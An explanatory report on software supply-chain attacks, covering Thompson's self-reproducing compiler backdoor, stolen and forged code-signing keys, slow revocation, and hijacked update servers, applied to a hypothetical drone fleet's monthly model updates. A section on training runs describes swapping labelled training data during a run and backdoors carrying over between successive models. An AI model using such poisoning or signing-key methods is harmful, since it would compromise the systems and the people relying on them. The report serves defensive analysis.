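### Thompson's compiler

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to escape detection. But if all three used copies of the same corrupted compiler, they would produce the same backdoor and the results would match.

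Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such a compiler in his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He gave the lecture in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), and it was published as Thompson (1984), *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

His argument rests on the fact that a compiler is itself a program. Programmers usually write it in the language it translates, so they need an existing compiler to compile the next one. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, a character that computers represent by the number 11 and that programmers wanted to write as \v. The first time, a programmer had to write 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. The resulting compiler could translate \v, so the programmer could then replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number no longer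 appeared anywhere in the source, but every later compiler translated \v correctly because it inherited the number from the compiler before it.

Thompson then used the same inheritance for an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a second password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added another that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. This used a technique from an old programmers' puzzle, which is to write a program that prints its own complete text.

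He needed to compile this altered source only once. After installing the result as the official compiler, he could delete both alterations, leaving clean source code for both the compiler and the login program. Anyone who then recompiled the login program would still get one that accepted the second password, and anyone who recompiled the compiler would get one that still carried both alterations. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" could protect people from untrusted code. He added that he could have chosen other tools that handle programs, or even a processor's microcode, where such an alteration would be harder still to find.

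Thompson appears to have tried the attack on colleagues. *Trusting Trust*, a page of programmer's notes, reports that he later confirmed this. If the story is right, a small bug exposed this backdoor too, by making the compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed the growth and rebuilt the compiler in a way that happened to remove the backdoor.

Thompson's attack is more durable than SUNSPOT. Once SolarWinds removed SUNSPOT from the build server, the next build was clean. If a company used Thompson's compiler, the backdoor would return even after the company reinstalled its servers, audited its source and recompiled everything.

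The weakness of a self-copying compiler backdoor is that it has to recognise the compiler's source, and fit its additions into it, after other people have spent years changing it. SUNSPOT avoided this problem by doing nothing when a file had changed. If a self-copying backdoor skipped a version in this way, it would disappear from all later ones.

### Compilers that attackers have corrupted

Real attacks on compilers have been cruder. The blog post *Ken Thompson* (2016) gives two examples: a virus that infected the programming tool Delphi in 2009, and the 2015 corruption of Apple's Xcode, known as XcodeGhost.

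Programmers make iPhone apps with Xcode, a package of tools that includes a compiler. Downloading it from Apple was slow in China, so some developers there took copies from file-sharing sites. Somebody had added malicious code to these copies, which built it into every app the developers made with them. The developers signed the apps with their own keys, and Apple accepted the apps into its App Store. One was a version of WeChat, the most popular messaging app in China. The apps sent details about users' phones to a server the attacker controlled.

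As at SolarWinds, the developers' source code was clean and their signatures were valid. But a single corrupted tool affected many unconnected companies, and the attacker did not have to break into any of them. XcodeGhost confirms Thompson's point that a corrupted tool can put hidden code into programs whose source is harmless. Unlike Thompson's compiler, it did not copy itself into later versions, so developers could remove it by installing Apple's genuine Xcode and rebuilding their apps.

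The developers could also have avoided it by checking that their copy carried Apple's signature. This check would not help against a compiler that its own maker had unknowingly corrupted, which is the case Thompson described.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

David Wheeler, a computer scientist, set out a test for Thompson's attack in his doctoral dissertation and called it diverse double-compiling. The tester has a suspect compiler and the source code from which it supposedly came. The tester also needs a second compiler, written by other people, that can translate the same source. The test has three steps:

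1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. Call the result the bridge compiler.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with the bridge compiler. Call the result the rebuilt compiler.
3. Compare the rebuilt compiler with the suspect one, bit for bit.

The tester cannot stop after step 1, because different compilers turn the same source code into different machine instructions. The bridge compiler will therefore differ from the suspect one even if nothing is wrong. But the same source code defines what both of them do, so they should produce bit-for-bit identical output when they compile the same program.

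Suppose a toy language has only one command, "double", and a compiler for it has a source of three doublings, far shorter than any real compiler's. According to its source, this compiler translates each doubling as ADD, which adds a number to itself. The second compiler uses SHIFT, which has the same effect by moving the binary digits one place to the left. Someone may have corrupted the suspect compiler so that it adds an extra instruction, TRAP, whenever it translates its own source.

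| | If the suspect compiler is honest | If it is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect compiler's file | ADD ADD ADD | ADD ADD ADD TRAP |
| Its source, compiled with the suspect compiler itself | ADD ADD ADD | ADD ADD ADD TRAP |
| Step 1: its source, compiled with the second compiler | SHIFT SHIFT SHIFT | SHIFT SHIFT SHIFT |
| Step 2: its source, compiled with the bridge compiler | ADD ADD ADD | ADD ADD ADD |
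| Step 3: does the rebuilt file match the suspect one? | Yes | No |

The second row shows why a company cannot test a compiler by having it compile itself. The corrupted compiler reproduces its own file exactly, just as a clean one does. The second compiler doesn't contain the trap, so it produces a bridge compiler without one, and TRAP is missing in step 3.

The example assumes that the suspect compiler was compiled from its current source code by an earlier copy of itself. If an older version with different source code compiled it, the tester uses that version's source in step 1.

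The second compiler can be slow or produce inefficient programs, as long as it translates this source code correctly and does not contain the same trap. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the tester can make that harder by choosing an obscure second compiler or repeating the test with several.

The compilers must also produce the same output each time they compile the same code. Some write the time of day into every file or arrange its parts in a different order on each run. Results would then differ even without tampering, and the tester could not tell whether an attack had caused the difference. Programmers have to remove this variation before the test is useful.

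A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. The test also would not have caught SUNSPOT, because SolarWinds' compiler correctly translated the file it was given. Rebuilding Orion from the repository on a clean machine and comparing the two builds would have revealed the difference.

### The likeness to a training run

Training a model resembles compiling a program in that people can read the inputs, such as labelled pictures, code and settings, but few can inspect the output. Thompson wrote that programmers had to "train" the compiler to handle \v, and called the result "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

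An intruder on the drone manufacturer's training computers could use SUNSPOT's method. A program could replace one folder of labelled pictures when the monthly run began, then restore the originals afterwards. Reviewers would find correct labels in the company's data store, and the company would sign the resulting model. SUNSPOT's makers had to make sure their file would compile. The intruder would not have that problem, because a training run accepts wrong labels without reporting an error.

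Hidden behaviour could also pass between AI models, much as Thompson's backdoor passed between compilers, if each month's model starts from the previous month's weights or if one model helps to train the next. This could happen even after the manufacturer had cleaned up the data. However, training has no exact copying mechanism like the one in Thompson's compiler, and new training may weaken what the old model learned.

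Diverse double-compiling doesn't carry over to AI training, because it needs repeatable output and two untampered training runs produce different weights. Comparing successive versions is also harder for models than for ordinary software. ReversingLabs argued that comparing Orion's versions would have raised alarms, since a mature component had suddenly gained the ability to examine other running programs, change account privileges and shut down the computer. But when the manufacturer retrains its drone model, a large share of the weights may change slightly even if nobody has tampered with it. An inspector who compared May's file with June's could find millions of differences and have no simple way to pick out the ones that mattered.

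## Stolen and forged signing authority

SolarWinds itself signed the intruders' backdoor, so they didn't need its private key. Other attackers have obtained valid signatures by stealing a key or by forging the certificate that authenticates one. The victims' computers checked these signatures correctly and accepted the files.

### Stealing the key: Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its makers had signed some of its files with private keys belonging to Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies. The worm spread mostly through USB sticks and local networks, not updates, and had infected about 100,000 computers by late September 2010.

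The signed files were drivers, programs that run inside the operating system with almost unlimited access to the computer. Windows treats unsigned drivers as suspicious, and some versions won't install them. According to Securelist, the drivers helped hide the worm. Stuxnet took control of machines through separate code, which changed the speed of the centrifuges. The stolen keys only helped it go unnoticed. The rest of the worm probably took five to ten core developers about six months, with a copy of the plant's equipment to test on.

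A timeline from the University of Texas at Austin dates the first driver signed with Realtek's key to 25 January 2010. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the Stuxnet worm on 17 June, nearly five months later. VeriSign, the certificate authority, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day, a new driver signed with JMicron's key appeared.

Nobody has established how the thieves got the keys. F-Secure noted that both companies had offices in the same Hsinchu science park, which would fit a physical break-in but may be a coincidence.

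### Forging a certificate: Flame

Flame was a spying program whose makers forged a certificate so that its files would pass as Microsoft updates. They exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function. A signature covers only a file's hash, so it also fits any other file with the same hash. Two files with the same hash are called a collision, and finding one is infeasible with a sound hash function. Researchers produced MD5 collisions in 2004, and in 2008 a team that included the cryptographer Marc Stevens used one to create a false certificate authority. Microsoft then barred certificate authorities from using MD5 starting in January 2009.

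But Microsoft overlooked its Terminal Server licensing system, which still used MD5 for the certificates it issued automatically to business customers. Customers needed these certificates only to manage licences, but they could also use them to sign code, and the chain of checks behind the certificates ended at a key that Windows trusted.

One obstacle remained, according to Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012). Each licensing certificate contained a field marked as critical, and Windows Vista and later versions reject a certificate if they don't recognise a critical field. The attackers needed a certificate without it, and got one in three steps:

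1. They requested ordinary certificates until they could predict the serial number and dates of a future one.
2. They computed two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was the certificate that Microsoft's system was about to issue, and the other lacked the critical field.
3. Microsoft's system signed the first, and the attackers copied its signature onto the second.

The forged certificate is dated 19 February 2010. On 28 May 2012, 27 months later, Kaspersky and two other groups announced that they had discovered Flame. Stevens analysed the forgery for CWI (2012), a Dutch research institute, and found that the attackers had developed their own method instead of using the one his team had published. He said this required "world-class cryptanalysis".

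The certificate worked on every version of Windows, but the attackers still had to deliver their files. Microsoft said, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that they also had to intercept a computer's requests to the update service and answer in its place. F-Secure reported that Flame had a module that attempted this, but that nobody had used it in large-scale attacks. The attackers therefore seem to have deceived few computers with the certificate.

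Six days after the announcement, Microsoft invalidated every past and present certificate authority connected with the licensing system. It later gave the system a separate root key that Windows does not trust.

### Using the owner's signing system: ASUS Live Update

ASUS installs a program called Live Update on most of its computers. In 2018 attackers put a backdoor into a copy of that program, got a valid ASUS signature on it and distributed it from the company's own servers. Securelist found the altered program on the computers of more than 57,000 Kaspersky users. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) estimates the total at about 500,000 computers, while SecurityWeek's *Hijacked Software Update Utility Could Have Impacted Over 1 Million ASUS Users* estimates over a million.

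The attackers targeted only about 600 of these machines. The backdoor contained a list of hashed MAC addresses, the numbers that identify network adapters. If the computer's address was on the list, the backdoor downloaded a second program. Otherwise it only wrote one small file. Some addresses on the list belonged to software that gives many computers the same address, so for those targets the attackers also listed the address of the physical network card.

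This precision helped the attack stay hidden. It ran from June to November 2018, and Kaspersky found it on 29 January 2019. In June 2018 a Reddit user had already posted a screenshot of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. Another user reported something similar in September, and ASUS advised him to run a virus scan. If a corrupted drone update acted only on listed serial numbers, a force that tested it on any other aircraft would likewise see nothing wrong.

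Kaspersky could not tell whether the attackers had copied ASUS's keys or used a computer on the company's network that could sign with them. Using such a computer would resemble SolarWinds, except that these attackers modified a finished ASUS file from 2015. ASUS signed other products under a stricter type of certificate, which requires hardware protection for the key, and the attackers apparently could not use that one. Such hardware prevents an intruder from copying the key, but not from getting files signed if they can send them to the signing system.

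### Signed malware in large samples

Ordinary criminals sign malware too. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, examined 153,853 signed files drawn from antivirus reports. It counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, which left 325. Of these, 189 were properly signed. Most of the others had signatures copied from other programs. These signatures did not match the files, but they could still fool 34 antivirus products.

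The researchers assumed that a certificate's key had probably been stolen if the certificate had signed both malware and harmless software. They found 72 such certificates. Eight owners confirmed the abuse, and five of them had not known about it. In another 27 cases, certificate authorities had issued certificates to people posing as legitimate companies.

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 3.2 million signed malicious files, including adware and other unwanted programs. About 228,000 of the files were outright malware signed with certificates from publicly trusted authorities, 11,797 certificates in all. The researchers could attribute only 238 of these certificates to stolen keys, but authorities seldom publish the reason for a revocation, so the true number could be far higher. Malware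 signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days after signing.

Both studies rely on antivirus products to catch the malware, so they would miss a forgery as good as Flame's. The 66-day average is probably a poor guide to what a careful government could achieve. Stuxnet's first signed driver lasted more than twice as long, and the ASUS attack lasted more than three times as long.

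Attackers can also target the authorities that issue certificates. Antipov (2026), in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, reported that hackers had entered the systems of DigiCert, a large certificate authority, through a screenshot in a support request. The article's headline refers to 75 stolen signatures. A drone manufacturer that installs its own public key at the factory does not depend on an outside authority, but it also has no outside authority to help if the matching private key is stolen.

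### Why revocation is slow

A certificate authority revokes a certificate by adding its serial number to a published list or by reporting it as revoked when a computer checks its status. Kim, Kwon and colleagues found in *The Broken Shield* (2018) that authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it had appeared. Authorities often never revoke such certificates, and Zhao and colleagues found that they had revoked only 17.56% of the publicly issued certificates used to sign malware.

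Revoking a certificate may also leave the signatures on old malware valid, because of timestamps. Certificates expire after a few years, but people keep using programs for longer. A software company can therefore have an independent service certify when it signed a file, and Windows will continue to accept the file after the certificate expires. When an authority revokes a certificate, it chooses the date the revocation takes effect, and signatures timestamped before that date remain valid.

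Suppose a company gets a certificate on 1 January, a thief copies its key on 1 March, and the certificate authority finds out in May. The table shows what happens to four timestamped files, depending on the revocation date the authority chooses.

| File and date of signing | Revoked from 1 April | Revoked from 1 March | Revoked from 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's program, 10 February | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
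| Thief's malware, 5 March | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Company's program, 20 March | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Thief's malware, 10 April | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

The best revocation date for a stolen certificate is the date of the theft, but the certificate authority seldom knows when that was. If it chooses too late a date, malware signed before that date still passes the signature check. If it chooses the date the certificate was issued, every program the owner signed with that certificate stops passing too. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had set too late a date for 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates, which left 2,792 malicious files with valid signatures.

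People are reluctant to revoke stolen certificates because doing so can break legitimate software. In 2010 Securelist wrote that revoking Realtek's certificate "simply isn't feasible", because so many of the company's programs would stop working. VeriSign did revoke it, but this only prevented the thieves from signing more files. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* said that existing drivers would still load without any warning. ASUS had used its two compromised certificates to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files, and a month after Kaspersky's warning it was still signing new software with one of them.

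A computer without a connection cannot check whether an authority has revoked a program's signing certificate. Under industry rules, it should then treat the program as unsigned, but some systems accept it instead. In a drone fleet, an enemy could block updates under the strict rule by jamming the radio link. Under the lenient rule, an enemy with a stolen signing key could jam the link so that the drones kept accepting the key after its certificate was revoked.

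Some certificates can no longer be revoked. An authority has to sign its revocation notices, and Windows requires it to use the same key that signed the certificate. Once the authority's own certificate for that key expires, the authority may have to destroy the key. Zhao and colleagues found 3,789 abused certificates in roughly this position, which they call "ghost certificates".

### Keys built into hardware

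In 2023 a ransomware group stole 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, another Taiwanese computer maker, and private keys became public. In *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), the firmware security company Binarly counted leaked firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166.

Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before the computer starts. During production, the manufacturer burns the hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset. This prevents malware from substituting another key later, but it also prevents the manufacturer from replacing a key that has leaked. Anyone who has the leaked private key and can write firmware to an affected machine can install altered firmware that passes the check. Binarly examined MSI's published firmware and found no sign that anyone had inserted malicious code.

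In their conference talk *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Binarly researchers Matrosov and Pagani (2025) explained that devices were still vulnerable to leaks from years earlier because nobody could change the fuses. They also described a new leak, in which the computer maker Clevo had included its Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package.

They contrasted this with a leaked key for Secure Boot, another start-up check, which keeps its keys in rewritable memory. About a tenth of the 80,000 firmware images in Binarly's collection contained test keys that manufacturers should never have shipped, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly publicised the problem in 2024, and by October 2025 it was finding almost no new firmware with the fault. Older machines presumably still have it unless their owners have installed an update.

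### Exposed keys at AI companies

On 31 March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. An automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. That process had access to the certificate for ChatGPT's desktop application, the Atlas browser and two versions of the programming tool Codex. A thief could have used the certificate to make fake OpenAI apps that devices would accept as real, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) from the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library.

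OpenAI hired an outside investigator and concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, because of the order in which the steps ran (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, OpenAI, 2026). It found no misuse of the certificate but replaced it anyway. The underlying mistake was a setting that let the process fetch the latest version of a component, however new, instead of a specific version that someone had checked.

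OpenAI waited until 8 May to revoke the old certificate because revoking it might make Macs block new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps. It could wait because Apple also approves each app separately, in a second check called notarization. OpenAI had stopped new approvals under the old certificate, so by default a Mac would block a fake app even if its signature was valid.

OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates again within weeks. On 11 May attackers compromised TanStack, another common library, in a campaign that also hit projects from the French AI company Mistral, according to CyberInsider (2026). The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers and stole some credentials from code repositories that also held signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the incident affected its signing keys for Windows,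 macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI again found no misuse. After the first incident it had begun introducing protections that would have blocked the malicious download, but these two computers did not have them yet.

All of these keys sign applications, not model weights, so a thief could not have used them to change the models on OpenAI's servers. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the keys were not misused. Even so, malware in an ordinary library got close to a leading AI developer's signing keys twice in six weeks.

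In October 2026, attackers misused the release process of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how they stole access tokens using a leaked key that nobody had revoked, then published a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

That same month, other criminals exploited AI companies' signatures without stealing anything. *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reported that they had packaged genuine signed programs from OpenAI and Anthropic so that the programs loaded malware. A signature on one file does not cover the other files it loads, so the drone model's signed manifest would also have to list the model's settings and supporting files.

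### What a thief could do with the fleet's key

Suppose someone copies the private key that the drone manufacturer uses to sign its monthly models. The thief can sign any model, anywhere, without leaving a record in the manufacturer's systems. All 2,000 drones would accept the signature, but the thief would still have to deliver the file. Like Flame's makers, the thief could get between the drones and the update server. The thief could also break into the server or reach the drones through something like a technician's laptop.

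The file would also have to work with the drone's chip and software, and carry a higher version number than the current model if the drones check for that. A model that recognises nothing would be enough to ground the fleet. To take command of it, the thief would probably need to start from a copy of the current model, perhaps taken from a captured drone.

The damage a thief can do depends on which key they have. If the manufacturer uses separate keys for models and firmware, a thief with only the model key can't directly change the updating program or the list of keys it accepts. A thief who has the firmware key and can also deliver an update might replace that list and lock the manufacturer out of its own drones.

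An intruder who can only use the manufacturer's signing system is easier to deal with than one who has copied the signing key. The system may have recorded each signature, and the intruder can no longer sign anything once the company shuts them out. A copied key remains useful until no drone accepts it. If the company can't tell whether the key was copied, as happened at ASUS, it has to assume that it was and replace it.

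### Changing keys in the field

Changing keys is much easier if the manufacturer has prepared for it. Each drone could hold a root public key as well as the one for checking models. The manufacturer would keep the root private key offline in a safe and use it only to sign the list of model keys that the drones should trust. After a theft, the replacement could go as follows:

1. The manufacturer stops all releases and creates a new key pair.
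2. It checks the current model against its own records and signs it again with the new key.
3. It uses the root key to sign a new list, which includes the new model key, omits the stolen one and has a higher version number.
4. Each drone receives the list and the newly signed model together, checks the list with the root key, and from then on refuses any older list.

The list and the model have to arrive together. Otherwise, a drone that checks the signature each time it loads its model would reject the model it already has and could not fly.

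The manufacturer has an advantage over Realtek and ASUS because it makes all of the fleet's models and knows every genuine release. It can re-sign the one model it needs and then reject everything signed with the old key, without having to guess when the theft happened or worry about thousands of customers with old programs.

Drones in storage or out of radio contact are harder to update. If 1,700 of the 2,000 drones receive the new list in the first week, the other 300 will still accept models signed with the stolen key. The force could ground them until a technician has connected each one. The manufacturer could also give every list an expiry date, perhaps 60 days ahead. After that date, a drone would keep flying with its existing model but reject new ones until it received a fresh list. Jamming could then delay updates but could not keep a stolen key working for more than 60 days.

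None of this is reliable if the thief has already installed altered firmware, because a drone could report that it had changed its keys when it had not. Technicians would have to rewrite its memory from outside. If the manufacturer had burned a single key into each drone's chip, as MSI did with its computers, it would have to replace the circuit boards, which would take 100 working days at 20 drones a day.

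## Hijacked update servers and management channels, and their military effects

An attacker who steals a signing key still needs a way to get files onto the machines that accept it. An attacker who controls the update server can already do this, because the machines contact the server and install what it offers. Companies that run networks of devices usually also have a management channel that staff use to change settings or restart equipment remotely. Attackers have used both update servers and management channels to disable thousands of machines within hours, and some of those machines probably served an army.

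### NotPetya and the tax program

On 27 June 2017, computers across Ukraine restarted and displayed a ransom demand. Attackers had spread a destructive program called NotPetya through the update server of the small firm that made M.E.Doc, which many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The US and British governments attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. Paulus cites it as her example of a hijacked update.

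NotPetya's ransom demand was a disguise, since the attackers could not unlock a victim's files even after payment. From one infected computer, the malware spread through the company's network by itself, using passwords it found in memory and a leaked American hacking tool. A multinational could therefore lose its computers worldwide because one office in Ukraine used M.E.Doc. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and the White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft, so the attackers had little control over where it spread.

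The intruders had much finer control earlier. Researchers at the security company ESET found a backdoor in three M.E.Doc updates, the first from April 2017. The backdoor collected each company's registration number, which let the intruders identify whose computer they had reached. It fetched commands from M.E.Doc's own update server, so the traffic looked normal. For about ten weeks, the intruders could have spied on these companies or run programs of their choice on selected computers. They then gave up that access to destroy as much as they could.

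### Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe began to fail. They used KA-SAT, a network belonging to the American company Viasat. By Viasat's account, intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access system and reached the part of the network from which staff managed the modems. The intruders then sent genuine management commands to tens of thousands of modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect.

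Paulus describes the same event as malicious software delivered through an automatic update. The two accounts are compatible if the intruders used the management commands to install a wiping program, which seems likely because researchers later found one. The difference still matters for defence because a device that checks the signature on every update may execute an unsigned command to erase its memory, if its makers included one for repairs. The drone manufacturer could lose its fleet to such a command even if it protected its monthly models perfectly.

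Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement modems. In Germany, the attack cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept running.

The military effect is much harder to establish. The Ukrainian army relied on Viasat for battlefield communication, but Paulus calls the exact impact unclear, partly because the army also had Starlink, another satellite service. Starlink's terminals began arriving some days after the invasion, too late to help in the first hours. But an army that expects an invasion also has radios and telephone lines, and nobody has shown that Ukraine lost a battle or position because the modems failed.

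### A faulty update at CrowdStrike

In July 2024 CrowdStrike, the security company that analysed the SolarWinds build server, accidentally disabled far more machines when it sent a faulty automatic update to customers of its Falcon software around the world. Computers that received the update restarted and then crashed during start-up. Paulus gives an estimate of 8.5 million affected devices.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, by which time it had disabled an average of more than 100,000 computers a minute. At that rate, an update could disable 2,000 drones in little more than a second, so the number disabled would depend on how many were switched on and in contact with the server. Because the CrowdStrike file contained new detection rules rather than a new version of Falcon, it also went to customers who had chosen to receive new versions late. A drone force could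 make the same mistake if it tested every model carefully but let settings or map data through untested.

Repairing the computers took much longer, because staff had to reset them manually and visit those with encrypted disks in person. An attacker with the same access could have spread malicious code just as quickly, and would presumably have tried to make the repair harder.

The US Department of Defense and several of its contractors used Falcon, but the department announced that the outage, which disrupted airlines and hospitals, had "no impact" on its operations.

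### How armed forces come to depend on suppliers' servers

Armed forces buy the same office programs and databases as everyone else, as well as software for planning operations and running weapons. Paulus, who drew on more than 65 interviews, finds that armed forces often have no complete list of the software they use, let alone of the companies and components behind it. Military transport also relies on civilian infrastructure, and allied armies rely on each other's systems, so armed forces lack the authority to reduce some of the risk.

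An army may also have only one possible supplier for specialised software, which makes it hard to demand better security or to replace a supplier that stops providing updates. Procurement rules slow changes further because they were written for hardware.

In the 2010s Cloud Hopper campaign, people linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into cloud providers and used the providers' access to reach their customers. One target was Huntington Ingalls, the largest American military shipbuilder, which builds nuclear-powered submarines. Subcontracting can put citizens of a hostile state inside the supply chain without any break-in. Paulus cites a newspaper report that Belarusian engineers had built software for Britain's nuclear submarines.

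Armed forces will become more exposed to hijacked updates if they carry out plans for "software-defined defence", in which a central software platform could control large weapons and an update could change what a weapon does without new hardware. Most armed forces are far from this. Small drones are much closer, because they are cheap, their makers change the software often, and soldiers are used to updating them.

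Paulus also argues against expecting too much from such attacks. Paying an insider may be easier than breaking into a supplier, and blowing up a position in a war is often cheaper and quicker than hacking it. This objection is strongest for a single target. Shooting down 2,000 drones scattered across a country is expensive, but one corrupted update costs about the same for 2,000 drones as for 20.

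### COS Project and the claims of February 2024

Both sides in the war in Ukraine fly large numbers of civilian drones made by DJI, a Chinese company that opposes their military use and has stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine. Soldiers get the drones through intermediaries, and volunteers alter the software to make them more useful in combat, so many Russian drones depend on servers run by small groups of enthusiasts.

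On 8 February 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence claimed to have attacked one such group. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024) describes software that Russians used to modify DJI drones, set up control panels, send video to command posts and fly drones from a computer. The project's servers also supported a system for telling friendly drones from hostile ones. According to the agency, the servers stopped working, and the software then treated its users as "foreign" and locked them out. The agency said that flying the drones from their remote controls was "probably impossible", and that the Russians' attempted fixes included switching to manual control.

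The announcement does not name the project. *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, an analysis by Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity expert at Tufts University, identifies it as COS Project, which made custom firmware for drone controllers and monitors. Shakirov describes the damage more narrowly than the announcement does, saying that users could not update their controllers through the project's servers. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking group, also took credit.

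Shakirov thinks the attackers flooded the servers with traffic, though he does not rule out other methods. Flooding a server makes it unreachable but does not give the attacker control over what it sends out. If that is all that happened, the COS Project case involved disruption but not capture. The agency's larger claim could be true if the software needed the server's permission to run, but the claim comes from one side in a war and does not include the number of drones affected.

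### The breach of the "1001" servers

In early July 2025, an attack on another Russian volunteer group came closer to capturing an update channel for military drones. The group, whose name translates as Russian Hackers for the Front, makes firmware called "1001". The firmware first supported the Mavic 3, a small DJI quadcopter that both armies use widely, and later other models.

The firmware removes limits that DJI built in. A modified drone no longer broadcasts its identity to detection equipment, can enter no-fly zones and can fly higher, farther and without GPS. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, the firmware also lets the drone use larger batteries. Shakirov reports that nobody could restore a drone's original software after "1001" was installed.

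The group distributes the firmware through service centres instead of letting soldiers download it. It supplies the centres with specially prepared laptops, called terminals, which receive new versions from its server. Soldiers bring their drones to a centre, where staff install the firmware from a terminal. The group apparently chose this system to keep "1001" away from civilians and the Ukrainian army, although copies seem to have leaked occasionally. By August 2024 there were more than 400 centres, some close to the front.

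The group has published several totals for the number of drones it has modified:

| Date | Claimed total | Average since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 | – |
| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 | about 500 a day |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 | about 560 a day |

Sam Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, questioned an earlier figure of 90,000 and argued that no outsider could check it. Shakirov considers the totals plausible because they require each centre to modify only one or two drones a day. That rate makes the work feasible but doesn't prove it was done, and the group has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The figure of 250,000 also counts every drone the centres ever modified. Small drones don't last long at the front, so even if the figure is correct, far fewer would have been flying in July 2025.

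The intruders got into the group's servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and then shut the servers down. The group told its service centres to disconnect the terminals in case the intruders could still reach them. It first said a backdoor in the firmware was extremely unlikely, then checked the firmware that centres had installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

This finding is reassuring but limited, because the developers were checking their own product and had a strong incentive to reassure the soldiers who used it. If the intruders had been in the servers for longer than a week, they could also have altered an earlier version and then restored the original.

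If the attackers had replaced the firmware and said nothing, the terminals would have fetched the altered version. Drones already at the front would not have received it, because they got new firmware only when somebody brought them to a centre. At 560 drones a day, a week of undetected tampering would have reached about 3,900 drones, plus any that came back for a newer version. The drone manufacturer with 2,000 aircraft and automatic monthly updates would be much more exposed than this improvised system. The group designed its distribution model to protect its secrets, but the model also limited how quickly anyone who captured the server could spread altered firmware.

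The known effect was a pause in modifying drones. Shakirov estimated that it delayed 500 to 560 drones a day, but noted that soldiers could use other modified firmware. The pause was probably short, since The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025), published later that month, described the disruption as brief. A three-day pause would have delayed about 1,700 drones. Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack at the time, and Shakirov considers Ukrainian military intelligence a reasonable guess.

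### Attacks on drone makers in 2026

In autumn 2026, intruders put malware into an update for software that the German army uses with its reconnaissance drones. The manufacturer, Quantum Systems of Munich, also supplies Ukraine. Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı*, citing Der Spiegel, reports that the company detected the attack at the end of October.

The altered program was QBase, ground software that operators use to plan missions, monitor flights and process the drones' recordings. *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* ("Hackers grounded German military drones"), a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), is the fullest account. The intruders placed an infected file on the QBase update server, and it reached servers belonging to the German army and other customers. Nobody has confirmed that it infected any drone, and the number of customers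 who installed it is unknown.

The army grounded all of its Quantum Systems drones, so they missed a military exercise. Flights had resumed by 13 November. No other customer grounded its drones, although the company also supplies the armed forces of Spain and the Netherlands.

According to Udinmwen's *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (2026), Quantum Systems says there is "no risk" to operators. The company may be right, but it has not disclosed how the intruders got in or what the malware did, so outsiders cannot tell whether the file had a valid signature. The file had left the manufacturer before anyone stopped it, though accounts of how it was discovered differ slightly. Коммерсантъ's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) credits a check on the customers' servers, while Antipov says the update aroused suspicion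 because it was sent out in an unusual way.

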